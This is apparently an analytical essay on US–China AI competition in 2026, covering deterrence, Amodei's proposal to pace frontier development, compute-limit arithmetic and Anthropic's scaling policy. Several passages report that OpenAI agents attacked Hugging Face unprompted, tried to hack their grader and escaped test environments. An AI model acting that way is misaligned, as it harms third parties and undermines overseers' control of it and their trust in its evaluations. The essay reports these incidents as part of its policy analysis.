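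RAND's objections are strong reasons not to adopt sabotage as a policy, but weaker grounds for predicting that nobody would try it. Poor intelligence may restrain a calm government, but it may also lead a frightened one to attack a project that was never close to success. A saboteur could also reduce a lead without destroying hundreds of targets. Epoch AI estimates that training a model with a new method takes about three months, so a developer that had to restart after an intruder ruined one such run could lose nearly half of a seven-month lead.

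Sabotage would probably only delay AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI but not halt it permanently, and that stronger defenses could make deterrence more dangerous. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. RAND's alternatives depend on such defenses. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict. Mazarr adds formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's projects, along with hidden and dispersed data centers.

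The promises would matter as much as the defences, because defences alone could convince Beijing that it had to act before Washington finished building them. Dispersal, like the new design for the Abu Dhabi campus, could slow the companies' training of large models and so reduce the lead it is supposed to protect.

### Why a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country has reason to race only if, as supporters of a race already believe, superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and rival governments understand this and want above all to survive. They do not claim that either belief is true, but they find that three dangers would follow if both were: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the concentration of power in the few people who command it.

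The danger of war leads to a dilemma. If China can steal the results of the American project, it keeps pace, and the race gains little. If it cannot, it may attack while the project is still unfinished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out for the United States, and none suits the companies' plans:

1. China might not have understood what superintelligence means. But in that case it would not be racing, and the main reason for an American race would disappear.
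2. The United States might hide its progress. That would be difficult when a project needs huge amounts of power, equipment and skilled staff.
3. China might think it could still win, and therefore hold off. That requires a close race, which would leave no time for safety.

The third possibility conflicts with how Amodei wants to use the lead. The buffer that would let the democracies be careful could also convince China that it had lost. Building the lead slowly might not help, since China would see the outcome coming and have more time to intervene.

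The authors argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table gives the payoffs in their example.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
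| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *c* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*c* on average and racing is worth 2*c* + (1 − *c*), so restraint is better whenever *c* is above one in nine. Cooperation could therefore make sense even if verification were imperfect. But the result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, each side would need to think the other was more likely than not to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. Amodei puts a very high value on a democratic victory, so he could accept the reasoning but reject the numbers.

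In another example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds. An agreement that cut the second risk below 10% would reverse the decision, so effective inspection is very important. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. That is hard to believe when Anthropic and OpenAI sell their leading models to ordinary businesses. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from a commercial one that used the same chips and many of the same methods.

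Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing before it changes the military balance. No single moment would then force a rival to attack. If he is right, a lead would be less provocative but also less valuable, so the companies cannot easily claim both that it would be decisive enough to justify the race and that it would come too gradually to frighten China.

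### Is China racing to superintelligence?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay proposing to slow AI development while denying China chips. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The state newspaper Global Times printed the ministry's reply with comments from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow the country down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation,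 an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

These comments served the government's interests, but Xiang identified a real difficulty. Liu's phrase also implies a risk for Anthropic, because governments protect their own strategic infrastructure and plan attacks on their enemies'. The more Anthropic convinces others that its models will decide the balance of power, the more reason Beijing has to treat the company's data centers as targets.

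China's proposals for governing AI reject the idea of a restricted coalition. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Both proposals suit China's interest in access to foreign technology and would not prevent it from using AI to watch its own citizens, but they may still appeal to governments outside Amodei's coalition.

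The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is mixed. Chinese laboratories compete hard, and Z.ai's cofounder expected to match Claude Mythos Preview before the end of 2026. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told NDTV that both countries see AI as one of the most important areas of competition. But Chan found Chinese policymakers more interested in factories, hospitals and robots. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which the use and spread of AI matter as much as the strength of the best model.

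Beijing's restrictions on purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips are better evidence of its aims than any statement. If it thought the first superintelligence would decide its fate, it would probably have let Chinese laboratories buy every chip Washington offered. Chinese companies also publish most of their best models, which would be odd if China were secretly seeking dominance. China seems to want general technological strength, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings of a Chinese sprint in AI go beyond this evidence.

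That mostly supports the restraint premise, since China is unlikely to attack American data centers over a threat it regards as distant. But a few striking demonstrations could persuade Chinese leaders to share Amodei's beliefs about powerful AI, which would make an attack more likely.

### The dialogue, and whether a lead helps it

American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The newspaper called it their first under that arrangement, though the two governments had also held AI talks in May 2024. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese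 state news agency. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They were also setting up the channel so that either side could quickly warn the other of a serious incident.

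After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", while Xinhua quoted Xi more generally on keeping AI under human control. The agreement has no published definition of a major action and no means of inspection. Trump's endorsement of such a limit is still notable because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company insisted on a similar one.

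This record gives little support to Anthropic's claim that a large lead improves the prospects for safety talks. In May 2024, as NDTV notes, the United States had a comfortable lead, and China had not yet used rare earths against the chip controls. More than two years passed before the next talks. By September 2026 the lead was narrower and China had more leverage, yet the two sides agreed on a continuing dialogue and an incident channel. The comparison proves little, because the presidents, the trade disputes and the known dangers of AI had all changed. Both governments also had concrete incidents to discuss by then, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

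The opposite claim, that pressure drives Beijing away, also looks too simple. China promised more cooperation on AI three days after Washington announced the rule on rented chips. Economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing did so because it wanted to stop a spiral of new controls and saw Trump as its best hope. Pressure can therefore lead to meetings, but it has not yet led China to make a concession on how it develops AI.

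A larger American lead would make an agreement to limit AI safer for the United States but more dangerous for China. Suppose that either side could cheat and gain six months before anyone noticed. If the American lead were seven months, a cheating China would end up only one month behind. If the lead were 24 months, China would still be 18 months behind after cheating, so Washington could sign with little risk. But American cheating would then leave China 30 months behind, and to sign, Beijing would have to trust a country that had just denied it chips.

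Kumari writes that Amodei wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that breaking it would give no existential military advantage. An incident channel meets that standard whatever the size of the lead, and so would a joint effort to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. Limits on the speed of AI development would need inspection, and China would expect something in return. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if Washington wants cooperation, Beijing would like it to remove export controls and other "containment measures." Those measures sustain the lead, so Washington would have to give up part of that lead to get a broad agreement. Amodei's coalition, by contrast, asks China to concede first.

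Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China's pause on additional rare earth controls ends the same day. A new Congress takes office a week earlier, and Democrats have signalled that they will push for stricter chip controls in it.

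## The September 2026 proposal to slow down while staying ahead

In January 2026, Amodei described a lead over China as a buffer that would give democracies time to build AI carefully. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to start using that time by improving models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. Under this approach, which he called pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them act as their makers intend) and to let outsiders confirm that they are aligned. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop China from catching up. No other document from either company addresses so directly the premise that the leaders will use their lead for safety work.

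### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their models if left unchecked. Outsiders have little evidence to judge the claim. Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August, so any acceleration was then visible mostly inside the companies.

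His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too, and that every developer should act as if this one had been its own.

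If that forecast is right, American restraint would not remove the danger. Chinese models trail by about seven months, so Chinese labs could have agents of the same strength 13 to 19 months after the essay. These labs also publish far less safety testing than American companies. Amodei therefore has good reason to include China in the plan, however poor the prospects.

Amodei saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he now regards them as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time to improve alignment.

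### The three steps

The first step is embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer would give outside experts, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators alone would not slow development, but without them companies could not trust each other's promises to slow down.

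In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might block the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic raised as a possibility in June.

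The companies would also have to decide what to limit. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Leicht and Singer (2026) list several candidates: model capabilities, total compute, or the split of resources between running current models and developing new ones. Singer also cautions that the science of verifying such limits is at a very early stage.

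In the third, global step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking their compliance. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described this step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States kept withholding chips. Beijing called the plan a bid for hegemony.

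Amodei did not insist on the order of the steps. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests starting with domestic measures, although the group's earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed within a jurisdiction. Someone would have to choose that level, but a regulator could then compare a date with a measured capability. Such a rule is easier to check than Amodei's standard, under which companies take "adequate time" for safety.

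### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei argued that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as they are ahead. He thought that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if those projects avoided the risks, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which criticizes the argument, quotes this reasoning.

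A simple model shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American developers work at a fraction *f* of their full speed for *T* months, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead then shrinks by (1 − *f*) × *T* months. To go from a seven-month lead to a three-month one, American developers could work at half speed for eight months or at three-quarters speed for 16. Either way, they would reach each level of capability up to four months later than they otherwise would, giving safety researchers up to four extra months.

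The year or two that Amodei wanted is therefore longer than the lead. If American companies reached a critical level of capability a year late and Chinese companies did not slow down, the Chinese companies would get there five months before them. scaling01 estimates a larger gap, with Chinese labs about 11 months from the current American level, but that is still less than a year.

Amodei's answer is to slow China's progress as well. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of Chinese hands, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, as Stan reports. Tighter controls would lengthen the lead while pacing shortened it. If all American developers slowed together, none would fall behind the others. He concluded that coordinated pacing could provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States'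 lead in AI".

The two parts of this plan are consistent, but they work on different timescales. Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within six to 12 months, while export controls take years to lengthen a lead because Chinese labs keep the chips they already have. An extra year or two of safety work would use up the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for by 2028. The estimates of compute suggest that tighter controls could produce a lead of only about a year at most. If so, Amodei would have to choose between the minimum time he wanted for safety and staying ahead.

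### Objections from both directions

Hawks thought the plan gave away too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, treated the slowdown as the plan's real purpose and sided with President Trump's instinct that winning comes first. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took the real purpose to be staying ahead, accusing Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it and noting that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

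Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. One country could lead in cyberattack while the other leads in robotics, manufacturing or adoption. Drones need minerals, factories and trained soldiers as well as good models. In his view, a lead matters if it lets one side do something specific to the other that countermeasures cannot stop, and if that advantage outlasts the next model release.

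This objection matters for pacing. The United States could protect a lead in a few dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, while slowing down elsewhere. But if a lead means the top score on a general index, any slowdown looks like a loss. Amodei's limit measures the lead as a single number of months, so it doesn't distinguish the parts of AI development that matter to security from the rest.

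Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, then assuming when he turns to China that the same systems will obey their governments. This is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. It says that Chinese projects run the alignment risks, and that they may dominate democracies even if they avoid those risks. The criticism still holds in a weaker form, because an American lead in AI that Americans cannot control has little military value. Using some of the lead to make AI safer may therefore make the rest usable. That argument favours pacing and weakens the case for keeping every month of the lead.

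His last warning, like Katzke and Futerman's, is that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. Pacing might reduce that fear if China could see the slowdown. But Amodei wants to lengthen the lead through export controls while using it to make time for safety work, and China will notice the controls long before it can verify the slowdown.

### What limits on compute would cost

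In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined the usual assumption that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed, and eventually overtake it. It concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. Under one policy it considered, governments would limit what companies put into development, for instance by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate research. Under the other, companies would develop models at full speed but hold each one back longer for testing.

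Limiting American compute would shorten the lead less than it might seem, because each step up in capability needs a multiple of the previous compute. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 13 months for a 16-fold compute advantage, each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months. The table applies this rate to the present lead of seven months. This rough extrapolation assumes that Chinese labs keep their compute and continue to gain as much from copying as they do now.

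| Share of compute American labs keep using | Advantage over Chinese labs | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 12 times | 5.7 months |
| Half | 8 times | 3.8 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 0.5 months |

American labs could give up a quarter of their compute and lose little more than a month of their lead. Giving up half would cut the lead by about half. If compute on both sides then kept growing as before, the loss would not grow from year to year.

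The benefit is just as limited. A compute cut that shortens the lead by three months delays American models by three months, so safety researchers get only three extra months. To gain a full year this way, American labs would have to cut their compute to about a thirteenth, and they would lose their lead before compute fell to a fifth. Compute limits can give safety researchers an extra year only if China slows down too.

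ChinaTalk expects that a slowdown by American labs would also slow Chinese labs, at least partly. It describes Chinese labs as "drafting", like cyclists who ride behind others to save effort, and prefers this word to "distillation" because the labs gain from American ones in more ways than by copying outputs. The table therefore probably overstates how much of the lead would be lost. ChinaTalk concludes that compute limits would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, and that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

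The rate of 3.25 months per doubling is uncertain. The November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper figure, a single halving would eliminate the present lead unless Chinese labs also gained less from copying.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion to ChinaTalk's by another route. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage in compute, about nine to one between the two countries as a whole, matters more than its lead of a few months in research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.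 Those figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so an American lab that halved its research compute would work about 30% more slowly but still about a third faster than its Chinese counterpart.

Under this model, a lab could match Chinese research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. But the model also implies a growing American lead, whereas Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. Copying may have offset the American speed advantage. Parrack's figures describe a future in which AI does more of the research and compute converts more directly into progress, so the past record neither refutes nor supports them.

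Parrack also counts the compute left for other uses. If the United States has nine units and China has one, and China and an American lab each spend half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The United States would then have far more AI workers and defenders even if the best models on each side were equal. The ratio assumes that American research uses only half a unit in total. If four American labs each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be 14 to one, which hardly changes the argument.

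Ordinary safety rules would shorten the lead much less than any of these limits. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the transparency and testing laws then under discussion would add 1 to 2% to training costs and reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. At the Institute for Progress's rate, that would shorten the lead by about three days. Rules ten times as expensive would shorten it by about a month. The same post cited the institute's calculation that the advanced chip sales then under discussion could cut the American advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two. Going from ten to two would shorten the lead by seven and a half months, which is more than the whole lead. American decisions about selling chips can therefore affect the lead far more than decisions about testing models.

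### What holding back releases would cost

A release delay does not slow American development, so the lead inside the laboratories does not shrink. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January. If it releases the model immediately, Chinese labs match it in August, seven months later. Suppose instead that the company tests the model for six months and releases it in July.

The outcome depends on how much Chinese labs need the released model. If they gain about six months from copying and other kinds of following, as ChinaTalk supposes, and can begin only in July, they match the model around the following February. The true lead, counted from the model's completion, grows to 13 months, and customers still see a seven-month lead. If Chinese labs do not need the released model at all, they match it in August. The true lead is still seven months, but customers see a lead of only one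 month. The delay itself does not bring China closer to the best American model in either case.

ChinaTalk notes that delaying releases is not pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. This is the policy's main weakness. Delays give testers time to find out whether a model helps criminals build weapons or break into networks, but they do nothing about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. Delays also let companies accumulate powerful unreleased models, which are attractive targets for theft. ChinaTalk suggests that governments could combine delays with limits on compute.

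According to ChinaTalk, the delay would reduce American labs' revenue, though the lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese labs. For a developer that must keep raising money to buy compute, losing revenue could eventually reduce its lead as well.

### What could break these estimates

Both of ChinaTalk's results depend on how much Chinese labs gain from following American ones. If the American compute advantage is closer to five times than 16, compute alone explains the present lag and copying has contributed almost nothing. Chinese labs would then keep their pace when American labs slowed. Compute limits would shorten the American lead by the full amount in the table, and release delays would only make American products look less advanced. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's new defences against distillation work, a release delay will also slow Chinese labs less, though the American lead should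 already be longer.

One uncooperative American company could have a similar effect. Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, the world would face almost as much risk as before. The defector would also reduce the lead, because Chinese labs could learn from its new models while the others held theirs back. The estimates therefore depend on cooperation that voluntary pacing may not secure.

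Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail: China might pool its compute while American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling is a serious possibility because the national compute ratio is a poor guide to a contest between single projects. If American compute were split equally among nine companies, one project with all of China's compute would match each of them. Antitrust law would make it hard for the American companies to respond by merging their efforts.

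Pacing would shorten the American lead even more if export controls failed or the government approved chip sales to China. If such sales, smuggling or rentals cut the American compute advantage from 16 times to eight, and American labs then halved their own compute, the advantage would fall to four times and the lead to about two weeks.

Recursive self-improvement could invalidate the table's arithmetic, which treats a halving of compute as a one-time loss. If AI designs its successors, a lab with less compute may fall further behind in each generation, and a few months could decide who stays ahead. Limits on automated research would then restrict the activity that produces the largest gains. Amodei accepts this drawback because he thinks unchecked self-improvement is the main danger. But a Chinese lab that automated its research first would have the advantage he fears most.

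Parrack also thinks slowing down could lose almost no time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of its agents. A steadier developer might lose less time to accidents and finish as early as a faster one. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, and Parrack argues that the lead is illusory without that protection. Both points are plausible, but a slower developer saves time only if the slower pace prevents the accidents. OpenAI's record is as much a reason to improve containment at any speed as to slow down.

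### Washington's answer

The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support, and that Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The idea already had wide backing among employees of frontier labs. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 of their signatures on a July letter calling for the means to pace AI development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September.

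The support appears to have been sincere, but it was also convenient. Alberto notes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and doubts that the others can catch up. A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve that order, because limiting everyone's speed hurts a leader less than a challenger. Some readers dismissed the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, but that doesn't easily explain the essay's proposal for embedded evaluators, who would expose the company's failures to outsiders.

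President Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay appeared. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Kumari reports that he also said "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied indirectly, suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, in Alberto's paraphrase. Leicht and Singer thought Congress was unlikely to act in time, and Leicht noted that some thought the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

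Trump and Amodei agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether the US should use some of its own lead to slow down. On Trump's reasoning, no lead is large enough to justify slowing down, because the contest ends only when somebody wins. Amodei needs a government that wants the lead in order to make AI safer, but the Trump administration wanted it for its own sake. By December the administration had tightened the rules on rented chips, as Amodei had asked, but it had not adopted his proposed limits on the speed of AI development.

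The AI Futures Project saw political will as more of an obstacle than legal power. It thought the government could already require American companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation". The administration did move towards the first step. In late September, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Amodei wrote in November that it advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators. He also proposed principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pace the frontier more generally.

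Amodei was firmer in the November essay than in the September one about what he would not do. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also admitted that Anthropic is best able to pull its rivals towards safer practices when it leads them, but that its lead speeds up the whole field. A democratic lead also speeds up the field, since Chinese labs learn from whatever the leader releases.

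By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken voluntary actions that it hoped to formalise and that Amodei described as first steps towards the proposed law. It also kept releasing stronger models, and by late November Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead of the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. That does not prove that Anthropic kept its old speed, because nobody outside the company knows how fast it would otherwise have moved. The industry also had no agreed standard for judging whether a developer was pacing itself.

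OpenAI slowed down in September, when it paused training and cancelled a release. But its agents had escaped from test environments, so it would have had reason to stop them even if Amodei had written nothing. The companies had not announced a joint limit on the speed of development by early December. The clearest result of the proposal was that outsiders had started to look inside Anthropic.

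## What developers' safety policies say if a rival catches up

Amodei can slow down only if he has a lead to give up. For a few days in January 2025, the American lead seemed to have disappeared. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results similar to those of OpenAI's o1. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek had reached the top of Apple's App Store and unsettled American markets. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%.

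### Two reactions to R1

On 27 January Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Altman had already promised o3-mini for about that time before R1 appeared, so the main evidence that a Chinese rival changed OpenAI's schedule is his own statement. It shows that his first instinct when a rival seemed to catch up was to release models sooner, but it does not show that OpenAI cut its testing short.

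In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the lead had barely changed. He estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older" for much less money. The cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, so he thought somebody was bound to make a cheaper one. The difference this time was that a Chinese company did it first. He thought R1 had probably been very cheap to build on DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. Training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could briefly reach the same level. He expected that to end as spending rose towards billions.

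He then wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both the United States and China. China might then put more talent and money into military uses and, helped by its industrial base, take a commanding lead in everything. If China didn't get them, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep millions of chips from China. A writer for the technology site 404 Media said in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* that they would pick the American "AI dystopia" over the Chinese one if forced to, but denied that these were the only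 choices.

Amodei's estimate of the gap has held up well. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and in November 2026 he put the gap at generally six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He was also right about chips, but the larger chip advantage did not have the effect he expected. In 2025 he guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and that export controls would greatly widen the difference. The Institute for Progress now estimates a sixteenfold advantage. At the institute's own rate for converting chips into months of lead, that increase should have lengthened the lead by eight to ten months, but the lead is about the same.

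There are several possible reasons. DeepSeek never confirmed the reported total of 50,000 chips behind Amodei's guess, so the early gap may have been larger than he thought. Extra compute may help less than the institute assumes. Chinese labs may also have become better at copying. Amodei took no position on copying in 2025, but Anthropic now treats it as one of the two main reasons the lead is small.

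Neither of the two worlds Amodei described had come about by December 2026. China lacks millions of the best chips, partly because its own government restricted purchases of the H200, but its developers are still only months behind. Amodei also underestimated chip renting. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he worried less about renting chips to Chinese companies than selling to them, because the owner can cut off access at once. He still wanted large-scale renting stopped. Alibaba and ByteDance have since reportedly trained their flagship models on rented chips.

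In the same interview, a year before *The Adolescence of Technology*, he said that a lead gives American companies time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, they might spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. The same share of the present seven-month lead would be less than two months. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, Americans would have to fear both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination, a situation "where there are no options". He did not say what Anthropic would do if the lead disappeared.

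### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic addresses the possibility of a rival catching up mainly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The 2025 version restated a 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what rivals did. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for that later version, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

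Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table gives them as they stand in version 3.4 (July 2026).

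| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
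| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have built or will soon build such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better precaution | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

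The table has no row for a careless competitor that is close behind or ahead, the case that worries Amodei most. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, and says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the commitments do not cover, a possibility it spelled out in April.

A Chinese lab that caught up could therefore release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay. Anthropic would no longer have a significant lead, and its close competitors would no longer all be careful. Few leading Chinese labs publish safety evaluations, so the lab that caught up quite possibly would not publish them either.

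Anthropic does not name China in the policy. The closest reference is a recommendation that developers protect the most capable models even against users backed by "top-tier states". The term "competitor" includes American companies, and Amodei says that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If OpenAI were three months behind, Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese lab and still not count as leading. So the 12-to-24-month lead over China that Anthropic wants for 2028 would not by itself oblige it to slow down.

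A long lead over China could also help by leaving only American and allied companies close enough to count as competitors. If a law required those companies to be careful, Anthropic would have to be at least as careful, but Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026.

### Who decides that the lead is gone

The question became practical in November 2026. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if compute and better methods together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, they would bring an 81-fold gain in a doubled year.

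*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" rather than on current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's rate of progress and the second is about a single model.

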